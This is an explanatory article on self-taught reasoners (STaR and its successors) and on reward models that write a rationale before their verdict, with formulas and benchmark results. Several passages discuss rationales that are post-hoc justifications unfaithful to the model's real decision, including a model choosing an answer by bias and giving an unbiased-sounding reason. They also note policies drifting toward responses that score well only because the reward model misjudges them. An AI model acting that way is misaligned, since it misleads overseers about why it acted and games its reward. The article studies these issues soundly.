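# Self-taught reasoners and reward models that give reasons before a verdict

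## What rationales, labels and reward models are

A rationale is text that a language model writes to explain or work out an answer. The answer may be the solution to a word problem, a category for a sentence, or a judgment about which of two replies a person would prefer. Since 2022, many language models have learned to write a rationale before they answer. Their training usually checks only the answer, by comparing it with a label, which is the correct answer or human preference recorded in the training data. This check doesn't show whether the rationale helps the model reach its answer or only accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway.

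A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so a rationale can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When it first wrote out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, it gave the correct answer, 9.

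### Preference pairs and reward models

Open-ended requests often have no correct answer to record, so developers collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way of using these pairs. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability of each of their tokens. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, have people compare them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the policy, the model that will respond to users.

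A scalar reward model outputs a number s(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and no text. It is typically the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that turns its last internal representation into the number. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two such scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp s(x, y₁) / [exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂)] = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

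Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Training minimizes −log σ(s(x, winner) − s(x, loser)), averaged over the pairs. This penalty is largest when the model scores the loser far above the winner.

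The policy then learns to maximize the average of

s(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

over its own responses. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy can drift towards strange responses that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. Even with it, the policy inherits many of the reward model's mistakes. That is one reason for the interest in generative reward models, language models that write their verdict as text, usually after a rationale.

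Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against those of a reference model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several outputs for the same prompt. Training makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

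Self-taught reasoners and reward models that give reasons before a verdict can both output a rationale together with an answer. Outcome-only training rewards a correct final answer or verdict regardless of the rationale, but the update changes the probability of every token in the rationale too. A flawed rationale that happens to reach the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. Rationale supervision grades the rationale as well as the answer.

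Researchers compare reward models by counting how often each one favors the response that a benchmark lists as better. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench pairs responses that differ by a subtle error and also varies their length and formatting, which shows whether a model judges content or style. JudgeBench contains difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively right response and one wrong one. HelpSteer3 contains human preferences on general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts, and its held-out part measures agreement with annotators, which is not quite the same as correctness.

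### When a rationale is idle

The same notation covers a model that solves problems and a model that judges responses. Let x be the input (for a judge, the prompt and both responses), r the rationale, and y the answer or verdict. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a method by which a model learns from its own successful rationales, write a model that reasons first as

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

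Given an input x, the model draws a rationale r with probability p(r | x) and then an answer that may depend on r. The overall probability of an answer is the sum, over all rationales, of the probability of drawing that rationale and then that answer.

A rationale is idle, or decoration, when p(y | x, r) is the same for every r the model would write. In that case p(y | x, r) factors out of the sum over r, and because the probabilities p(r | x) add up to one, the rationale drops out of the formula.

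Suppose a model writes one rationale 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and reaches the correct answer with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.5 after the second. It is right with probability 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. A second model that is right with probability 0.74 after either rationale has the same accuracy, but its rationales make no difference to its accuracy. Test scores can't distinguish the two models, so telling them apart requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

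The definition concerns whether the answer depends on the rationale, not how good the rationale is. An idle rationale can be true and well argued, and one that affects the answer can lead to an error. A verdict can also depend on a rationale without depending on its arguments. If a judge opens with "Response A is better" and then looks for support, the verdict depends on that opening sentence, and the rest is post-hoc justification, a defense of a verdict already settled on other grounds. Dependence also comes in degrees, and a rationale may be idle on easy questions but affect the answer on hard ones.

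### Three ways a rationale can help

A rationale can serve as computation when the model answers, as a training signal, or as something a human overseer can check. It may serve one of these purposes without serving the others.

The evidence that reasoning helps a model compute its answer is clearest in problems with several steps. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It solved 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it reasoned first. When the reasoning came after the answer, it solved 6.1%, so producing the text was not enough to raise accuracy. Reasoning first raised LaMDA's accuracy from 7.6% to 44.9% on a set of multi-step problems, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on easy one-step problems. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) reports a starker difference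 on a task that required applying a logistic regression, a formula that weighs several numbers and returns a class. Models that saw worked examples in the prompt but answered without reasoning did no better than chance. With reasoning, the answers became as accurate as the written explanations.

Tasks that mostly involve finding a passage that contains the answer require less computation. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares the two orders on such tasks. GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it predicted first, while the order made no significant difference for Gemini-1.5.

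A rationale used as a training signal shapes the model's weights, and the model need not write one at test time. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) describes the simplest version, in which a small model learns to give the label and to write the rationale as separate tasks on the same inputs. Training minimizes the label error plus a weighted rationale error. After training, users ask the model only for labels.

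Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two kinds of help directly. They trained three small models on rationales from a larger one, placing the rationale either before or after the label. On all three question sets, the models did better with the rationale after the label, although in that order it could not affect the answer at test time. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on commonsense questions when trained on labels alone, 67.2% with rationales before the label and 70.9% with rationales after it. Shuffling the words of the rationales reduced accuracy only to 69.6% when they followed the label, but to 34.6% when they preceded it. A rationale with its words shuffled can thus be a good training signal, even though nobody could check it and it is useless as computation.

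The words in a rationale still have to be relevant to the question. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to flag unsafe prompts using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training it to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while a content-free sentence of the same length gave no improvement.

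A person can check some rationales on their merits. A correct proof, for example, is correct regardless of how the model arrived at it. But an overseer who wants to know whether a judge favored a reply for its accuracy or for its length needs an account of what determined the verdict. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, call a rationale faithful when it reflects the model's decision process, and distinguish this from a plausible rationale, which reads well to a person. Researchers were slow to examine the rationales themselves. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, complain that earlier work justified rationales largely by the accuracy they brought.

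### The first models trained on explanations

Models learned from human rationales before they learned from their own. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to explain the labels in a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Explanations were appealing partly because they are harder to fake than labels. A model given only the second sentence, and so unable to do the task properly, still got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting telltale words. Another model given only the second sentence wrote about 7 correct explanations in 100.

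Camburu and colleagues built one model that predicted a label and then explained it, and another that wrote an explanation first, from which a separate network predicted the label. The label-first model was 83.96% accurate, nearly the same as the 84.01% for labels alone. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but improved the explanations. When graded by hand, about 35% were correct in the label-first model (counting only items with a correct label), 50% in a basic explain-first model and 64% in one with an added attention mechanism. The order may not account for all of this improvement, since the researchers selected the label-first model for accurate labels and the other two for the fit of their explanations.

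The next year, *Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reported a more encouraging result. Rajani and colleagues collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and called the collection CoS-E. In their system, CAGE, one language model wrote an explanation from the question and the choices, and a second model used the question and that explanation to choose an answer. With three choices per question, accuracy on the development set rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the test set of a harder version with five choices, accuracy was slightly below the baseline, 55.7% against 56.7%. Rajani and colleagues used "rationalization" to mean explaining after predicting. In *STaR* it means, more narrowly, a training step in which the model is given the correct answer and writes a rationale for it.

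Larger pretrained models made a separate explanation module unnecessary. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained Google's T5 to write a label and an explanation as one string of text, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Models that produce both are called self-rationalizing. On e-SNLI, human raters accepted 90% of the largest model's explanations and 78% of the human-written ones. However, Narang and colleagues cautioned that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation unrelated to what caused its prediction.

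Wiegreffe and colleagues then measured what explaining did to the accuracy of a smaller T5. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones.

| Source | Data | Label only | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | e-SNLI | 84.01% | 83.96% | 81.71% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | CoS-E, three choices | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
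| Wiegreffe and colleagues | CoS-E, five choices | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The last column makes explaining first look worse than it should, because the network that picked the label in these pipelines received the explanation and, for CoS-E, the answer choices, but not the question. CAGE also gave its second model the question, which may be why it gained on the three-choice version of CoS-E, where the T5 pipeline lost almost sixteen points.

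In their review of this work, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) found no gain in task performance from using natural-language explanations as extra training targets, and no sustained gain from generating them before the prediction. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without improving at the task. They also warned about studies that supply human explanations at test time, because these tend to reveal the label. CAGE's second model reached 89.8% when given human explanations, but the people who wrote them had seen the correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues similarly concluded from the early literature that requiring explanations after the answer generally did not improve performance.

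Training models to explain their answers afterwards did not reliably teach them to answer for better reasons either. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models to give a label and then a rationale, and tested them on examples where superficial cues point to the wrong answer. Training with rationales could help when there were few training examples but tended to hurt when there were many. Results from prompting were somewhat better. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, found that explaining the examples in a prompt can improve performance, though only in large models.

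Early results with rationales after the label were disappointing, but Wadhwa and colleagues later obtained gains with the same order, which shows that it can work. Both the earlier and later work used CommonsenseQA. T5 lost accuracy on it when trained to add human explanations after its answers, while GPT-2 gained almost eight points from rationales written by a larger model. The models and training procedures differed, but so did the quality of the rationales. When Narang and colleagues had raters assess the human explanations in CoS-E, the raters judged that 16% of them supported their answers.

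## The case that reasoning produces the answer: self-taught reasoners

Human-written rationales were expensive and, as the ratings of CoS-E suggested, often poor. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues replaced nearly all of them with the model's own. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), uses a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with correct answers, and about ten worked examples. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the answers alone. That result is the main early evidence that reasoning produces the answer.

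### The training loop

Each round begins with the program prompting the model with the worked examples, followed by a training question. In one example, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, the rationale is that blotters are designed to absorb liquids, and the answer is "blotter". The model continues the pattern by writing a rationale for the training question and then an answer.

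The program compares this answer with the label. If they match, it saves the question, rationale and answer as a training example. If they don't, it discards the rationale and prompts the model again with the correct answer marked, a step called rationalization. If the model then reaches the correct answer, the program saves the new rationale but removes the hint from the question, as if the model had solved it unaided. Without rationalization, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, and progress stops once it no longer solves any new ones.

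The program then fine-tunes a model on the saved examples. It starts from the original pretrained model each time, because training one model continually could lead to overfitting. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy levels off.

One CommonsenseQA question asks for the result of instituting civil action. The choices are bad feelings, confusion, going to court, hurt feelings and sandwiches, and the labeled answer is "going to court". The table follows four possible rationales through a round. Zelikman and colleagues give versions of the top two, while the other two and all the probabilities are invented for illustration.

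| Rationale | Answer | Probability before | Reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A civil action results in a lawsuit. | going to court | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Someone who goes to court will probably have hurt feelings. | going to court | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| People who sue are usually angry. | bad feelings | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal procedures are hard to follow. | confusion | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

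If the model writes 100 rationales, about 40 end in the correct answer and pass the filter. Roughly 30 of these mention the lawsuit and 10 mention hurt feelings. A model that fitted the saved examples perfectly would write the lawsuit rationale 75% of the time and the hurt feelings rationale 25% of the time. Its accuracy on the question would rise from 40% to 100%. Real fine-tuning moves the probabilities only part of the way toward these values and also changes the model's behavior on other questions.

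A later variant samples many rationales per question. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original method generates only one solution per question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose it produces the rationale about angry people. The answer is wrong, so the program marks "going to court" as correct and prompts the model again. The model might now write that a civil action is a dispute for a judge to settle, and answer "going to court". That rationale enters the training set with the original, unmarked question.

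### The filter as a reward

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning on selected examples, but it approximates a reinforcement learning method called policy gradient. Let θ stand for the model's weights and y* for the correct answer to question x. The reward is 1 if the model's answer y equals y*, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on the question is

J(θ) = Σ p(r, y | x) · 1(y = y*)

where the sum runs over all rationales r and answers y, and 1(y = y*) is the reward. This sum equals p(y* | x), the model's probability of answering correctly.

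To raise J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases J fastest. The reward doesn't depend on the weights, so only p(r, y | x) changes. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σ p(r, y | x) · 1(y = y*) · ∇log p(r, y | x)

This is an average over the model's own outputs, so the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws rationales and answers, computes ∇log p(r, y | x) for each, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, which removes its term from the sum and has the same effect as discarding the example. The reward for a correct answer is 1, which leaves ∇log p(r, y | x), the gradient used in supervised fine-tuning. If the program draws each of the four civil-action rationales once, the estimate is one quarter of the sum of the gradients for the lawsuit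 rationale and the hurt-feelings rationale.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes STaR's training step as standard supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rationales obtained by sampling and verification. Like all outcome-only training, this step also reinforces the parts of a successful rationale that didn't help reach the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues list two ways STaR departs from the exact policy gradient. It uses greedy decoding, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which rationales the model explores, and it takes many training steps on the same batch of examples. Rationalization also departs from the exact gradient, because it samples rationales after the model has been given the answer, so they follow a different distribution from the one in the formula. An exact estimate would reweight these rationales to correct for the difference, but STaR trains on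 them without reweighting.

### Better answers from the same labels

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For addition, they generated 50,000 sums of numbers with one to five digits and drew 10,000 of them in each round. The rationale was a scratchpad showing the digits added from right to left, with each carry recorded. For 624 + 259, it starts with 4 + 9, shows a 3 written and a 1 carried, and ends with 883.

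Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, even with worked examples. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model solved 89.5% of all the sums, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it had learned sums one digit shorter. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had not been trained on.

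The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. The percentages for training questions are the share of questions from which each method obtained a usable example.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Training questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for an answer | 20.9% | almost none | 3.0% | almost none |
| Prompted for a rationale first | 36.6% | almost none | 3.1% | almost none |
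| Trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 30.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with rationalization scored 12.5 points higher than a model trained on answers alone. It nearly matched GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after other researchers trained it to answer directly. On GSM8K, STaR almost doubled the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone, but rationalization added little.

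The GSM8K scores are now only of historical interest. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured 85.9% for Qwen-3-8B, a model of similar size, before self-training it.

Both versions of GPT-J started from the same pretrained weights and had the same kind of questions and labels. One learned to answer directly, and the other to write a rationale first. If the rationales didn't affect the answers, learning to write them should have made little difference, but the model that wrote them was more accurate on all three tasks. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, it also learned from fewer questions. People had written only the few worked examples, so the improvement didn't come from a large supply of human reasoning.

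The argument is strongest for addition, where an incorrect scratchpad was extremely likely to lead to an incorrect answer, as we would expect if the model takes its answer from the scratchpad. If the model computed the sum without using the scratchpad, it could make mistakes there and still get the sum right.

However, the comparison with answer-only training was less even than it looks. In the addition experiment, STaR drew a new sample of 10,000 sums in every round, so over 16 rounds it could use far more sums than the baseline did. On CommonsenseQA, the researchers ran STaR until accuracy stopped rising and reported its best result on the development set, which favors STaR slightly. Its accuracy fell to 64.9% on the separate test set, although other models also lose several points there.

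Including the prompt's worked examples in the fine-tuning text for CommonsenseQA mattered more. When the researchers left them out, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.9% with rationalization, and from 68.8% to 60.9% without it. Training on answers alone gave 60.0%, so when the model trained only on questions it had solved unaided, almost all of its advantage depended on keeping the worked examples.

Further ablations, which remove or change one part of a method, show how much STaR relies on the labels. GPT-J reached only 42.1% on CommonsenseQA when it trained on all its rationales, whether or not their answers were correct, and 45.5% when it trained only on those whose answers agreed with a majority vote of its own samples. Both results beat prompting, so practice at writing rationales helps a little by itself, but most of the improvement required filtering the rationales by the correct answers.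 Training only on rationales written after a hint gave 69.2%, about the same as training only on unaided ones. Continuing to train one model instead of restarting from the original lowered the full method's accuracy from 72.5% to 70.6%.

Zelikman and colleagues concluded that writing a rationale first improves answers, but they did not conclude that any particular rationale explains its answer. On many questions the rationale could still be a post-hoc justification, and a model could even choose an answer in a biased way and give an unbiased reason for it.

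### What the filter lets through

The filter is based on the assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This assumption is more reliable when it is harder to be right by accident. A random guess almost never gives the sum of two five-digit numbers, but it is right one time in five on CommonsenseQA. Simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%. A guess passes the filter half the time when there are only two options, as there are for models that judge which of two responses is better.

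Zelikman and colleagues describe several kinds of bad rationale that passed. Some consisted only of the claim that the chosen answer had the required property. Others were true but irrelevant. When the model was asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran home, it wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". When the training prompts included hints, the model sometimes learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. In one case it wrote that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at the airport, then gave the labeled answer, "train station".

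GPT-J also got some math problems right by luck. When it solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer steps than the reference solution, it had usually made mistakes and still arrived at the correct number. One exception was a problem about a van with 180 bottles of drinks, which gave separate counts for cider, beer and mixtures and asked how many bottles the first house would get if it received half of each kind. The reference solution took seven steps, while GPT-J just divided 180 by 2.

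Sampling more varied rationales makes correct answers reached by luck more common. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, the addition scratchpads became nonsensical and learning stalled. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 72.0% instead of 72.5%.

Despite these failures, training seems to have improved the rationales on average. The researchers took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales by how well they justified the answer. These rankings measure how plausible the rationales are, not how faithful. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to a human explanation from CoS-E, though many of those explanations were very poor. The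 civil-action question was an exception, since the untrained model gave the lawsuit rationale and the trained one gave the rationale about hurt feelings.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, argue that unsound steps should become rarer over successive rounds. They analyze a simplified version of STaR, without rationalization, in which every step depends only on the step before it. Their smallest example has two steps with two options each, so two errors can cancel out and give the correct answer. If the model takes the correct step 60% of the time, it reaches the correct answer through sound steps with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and through two errors with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Unsound rationales then make up 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of those that pass the filter. A model that fits the saved steps exactly will take the correct step 69% of the time in the next round, and the unsound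 share will fall to 16%, then to 4% in the round after that.

This decline rests on the assumption that each step depends only on the previous one. Chang and colleagues defend it by citing research that attributes the success of step-by-step reasoning to small, reusable subtasks. But a language model can also use the original question at every step, so it could learn, for a particular question, to follow one error with the error that cancels it. If such a model fitted the same data exactly, it would always answer correctly and the unsound share would stay at 31%. Similarly, in the civil-action example, the lawsuit rationale is three times as likely as the hurt-feelings rationale both before and after training. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because they reuse steps across questions but can also memorize shortcuts.

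### Models that cannot start, and models that become overconfident

STaR can only strengthen reasoning that the model already sometimes produces. If no rationale ends in a correct answer, every reward is zero and there is nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a smaller and older model, couldn't begin to improve this way, even on addition. Rationalization doesn't fully remove this requirement, since the model must still be able to write a usable rationale when given the answer.

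Chang and colleagues state the requirement precisely for their simplified version. The loop can start if the model beats random guessing at every step, or if it equals random guessing at exactly one step and beats it at all the others. In the two-step example, a model that guesses at both steps gets as many correct answers from cancelling errors as from sound reasoning, so training on those answers changes nothing. The condition depends on how well a model does on a given set of problems, not directly on its size. When Chang and colleagues ran their version on GPT-2 and two newer small models, the rewards rose along the predicted curves.

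A different objection, from Yeom and colleagues, is that a model trained only on its successes never learns to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning and becomes overconfident. They tested such a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups to get the calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

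Their own method, EPICAR, keeps the failed solutions. It trains the model on correct solutions, as STaR does, and also trains it to output "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The table shows their results on MATH, a set of competition problems, after three rounds.

| Model | Accuracy: original | STaR | EPICAR | Calibration error: original | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
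| Llama-3-1B | 3.30% | 3.46% | 3.30% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.56% | 7.38% | 8.58% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.30% | 13.46% | 14.42% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.44% | 38.16% | 42.34% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.66% | 43.20% | 43.50% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.86% | 49.52% | 49.76% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Yeom and colleagues write that STaR consistently worsens calibration, but their figures are mixed. Calibration error rose in three of the six models, and rose sharply only in Qwen-3-4B. On GSM8K, which the models hadn't trained on, STaR reduced that model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. Training on successes alone therefore risks overconfidence but doesn't regularly cause it. EPICAR had lower calibration error than STaR in the four larger models but higher in the two smallest.

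STaR changed the six models' accuracy by between −3.3 and +3.7 points, and two of them got worse. These changes are relative to the original models, which already reasoned in writing when prompted, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-J's 12.5-point lead over answer-only training. But they suggest that three rounds of STaR add little to a model that already reasons fairly well.

### From STaR to reinforcement learning on checkable answers

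Hosseini and colleagues found another use for failed solutions two years before EPICAR. Their method, V-STaR, samples 16 solutions to each training problem in each of three rounds. The correct ones train the model that solves problems. DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem trains a second model, the verifier. At test time, the first model writes many solutions and the verifier selects the one it scores highest.

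With Llama 2 models, V-STaR was 6 to 17 points more accurate than earlier self-training and verification methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming. Some of its lead over STaR comes from choosing among 64 solutions, whereas STaR gives only one. But V-STaR also did better on GSM8K than a majority vote among the sampled solutions, so the verifier had learned something about which solutions to trust. It learned this from final answers in mathematics and test cases in programming, so a solution that succeeded by luck still counted as correct. Using the verifier to choose which correct solutions to train on did not substantially improve results on the one programming benchmark where the researchers tried it.

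STaR also learns slowly from hard questions. The gradient of p(y* | x) equals p(y* | x) times the gradient of log p(y* | x), so a question that the model solves 1% of the time has a hundredth of the weight it would have if training maximized log p(y* | x). *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) introduced TRICE, which maximizes log p(y* | x). With Google's PaLM 2-M, TRICE scored 74.7% on GSM8K and STaR scored 53.5%. TRICE found correct rationales for 98.8% of the training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR, and it also outperformed training on human-written rationales.

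All these methods need questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed this requirement by training a model to write short rationales while it reads ordinary web text. The model writes several rationales after each token and then predicts the tokens that follow. Each rationale's reward is

reward = log p(next tokens | text, rationale) − log p̄(next tokens | text)

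where p̄ is the average probability across the rationales written at that point. Training makes rationales more likely when they predict the text better than average. A small added network decides how much each prediction should rely on the rationale, because the first rationales are too poor to be useful.

STaR gives an idle rationale, one that doesn't affect the answer, the full reward whenever the answer is correct. Quiet-STaR scores each rationale's prediction against the average, so if the prediction is the same whatever the rationale, every rationale gets a reward of zero. It therefore rewards a rationale only for changing the prediction, but a rationale can improve the prediction without being sound or faithful.

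Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on mathematical web pages in this way. Its accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark. Longer rationales helped more. Rationales made little difference on the average token and helped mainly with tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Wei and colleagues' results on easy and multi-step problems show the same pattern.

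Writing a rationale at every token is slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages, ending with reinforcement learning that returns it to ordinary next-token prediction, so the rationales serve only as a training signal.

Current reinforcement learning on checkable answers is closer to the original STaR. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, learned through GRPO. As in STaR, the model writes its reasoning and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The main difference is that GRPO also learns from failures. If it samples the four civil-action rationales once each, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Training makes the two rationales that end in "going to court" more likely and the two that end in wrong answers less likely, whereas STaR would discard the wrong ones. The rationale about hurt feelings still gets the same credit as the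 one about the lawsuit.

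## The case that reward models judge better when they give reasons first

A preference label can serve as an answer key. If annotators preferred response A, then "A" is the correct answer when a language model is asked which response is better, and the model can learn to reach it the same way STaR trains models to answer questions. In 2024, several research groups applied this idea to reward models.

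A scalar reward model produces its score in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network's layers. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that such a model must therefore do all its reasoning about the response implicitly within that pass. A model that writes a critique first can build on its own earlier sentences and use more computation before it gives a score. Language models could already judge this way when prompted, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge, but without further training they generally matched preference labels less often than scalar reward models did. The new methods keep the written reasoning and add training on preference labels.

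### Three ways to train a judge

Mahan and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave the model a request and two responses, and asked it for a short comparison on points such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, followed by a verdict of A or B. They also told it to disregard the order and length of the responses. They compared three training objectives. In the formulas below, x is the request together with both responses, r is a rationale, and y* is the verdict that matches the label.

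The verdict-only version, which they call GenRM, writes no rationale. Training minimizes

−log p(y* | x)

so the model becomes a classifier that gives its output as a token.

STaR-SFT applies STaR's filter to the model's own judgments. Fine-tuning on those with the correct verdict minimizes

−log p(r, y* | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y* | x, r)

The rationale has many tokens and the verdict has only one or a few, so most of this penalty depends on how closely the model reproduces the rationale.

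STaR-DPO also learns from the failures. It pairs a rationale r₊ that reached the correct verdict with a rationale r₋ that reached the wrong verdict y₋ on the same input, and minimizes

−log σ( β log [p(r₊, y* | x) / p_ref(r₊, y* | x)] − β log [p(r₋, y₋ | x) / p_ref(r₋, y₋ | x)] )

where p_ref comes from the reference model. At the start of training, p equals p_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the successful output and halves that of the failed one. With β = 1, the value Mahan and colleagues used, the difference becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and the penalty falls to 0.22. If training doubled both probabilities, the penalty would stay at 0.69. The model therefore gains nothing by becoming more fluent in the style that good and bad judgments share.

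The STaR versions ran for three rounds, each on a fresh third of the data. Each round continued from the latest model, unlike in the original STaR. All three objectives use outcome-only training.

A judge that compares two responses can still provide a numerical reward for reinforcement learning. If p is the probability that a new response beats a fixed reference response, then under the Bradley–Terry formula, log(p / (1 − p)) equals the difference between the two responses' scores, and a developer can use that difference as the reward. The probability can come from the model's token probabilities or from repeated votes. An even split of votes gives a reward of zero, and if 24 of 32 votes favor the new response, p is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1.

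### Level on familiar data, ahead on unfamiliar data

Mahan and colleagues first trained their models on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. An AI model labeled the pairs, so accuracy on them measures agreement with that model rather than with people. The table gives accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which is out of distribution for the trained models.

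| Llama 3.1 8B judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.25% | 60.60% |
| Untrained, rationale first | 67.75% | 77.8% |
| Trained on verdicts only | about 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

Mahan and colleagues give two RewardBench scores for the untrained judge that reasons first, 75.18% and 77.8%. The table uses 77.8% because it fits their other figures. They report that the same judge scored 76.6% on the benchmark's reasoning part and 78.0% on the rest, and any average of those two scores must fall between them.

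On familiar data, the judge trained to reason, STaR-DPO, only matched a Bradley–Terry scalar model, the verdict-only model and PairRM, which compares two responses without writing anything. On RewardBench, it led the verdict-only model by three points, mostly because of the safety questions. It scored 91.0% on those, while PairRM, the best of the models that don't reason, scored 81.8%. On chat and reasoning questions, the verdict-only model did about as well as STaR-DPO.

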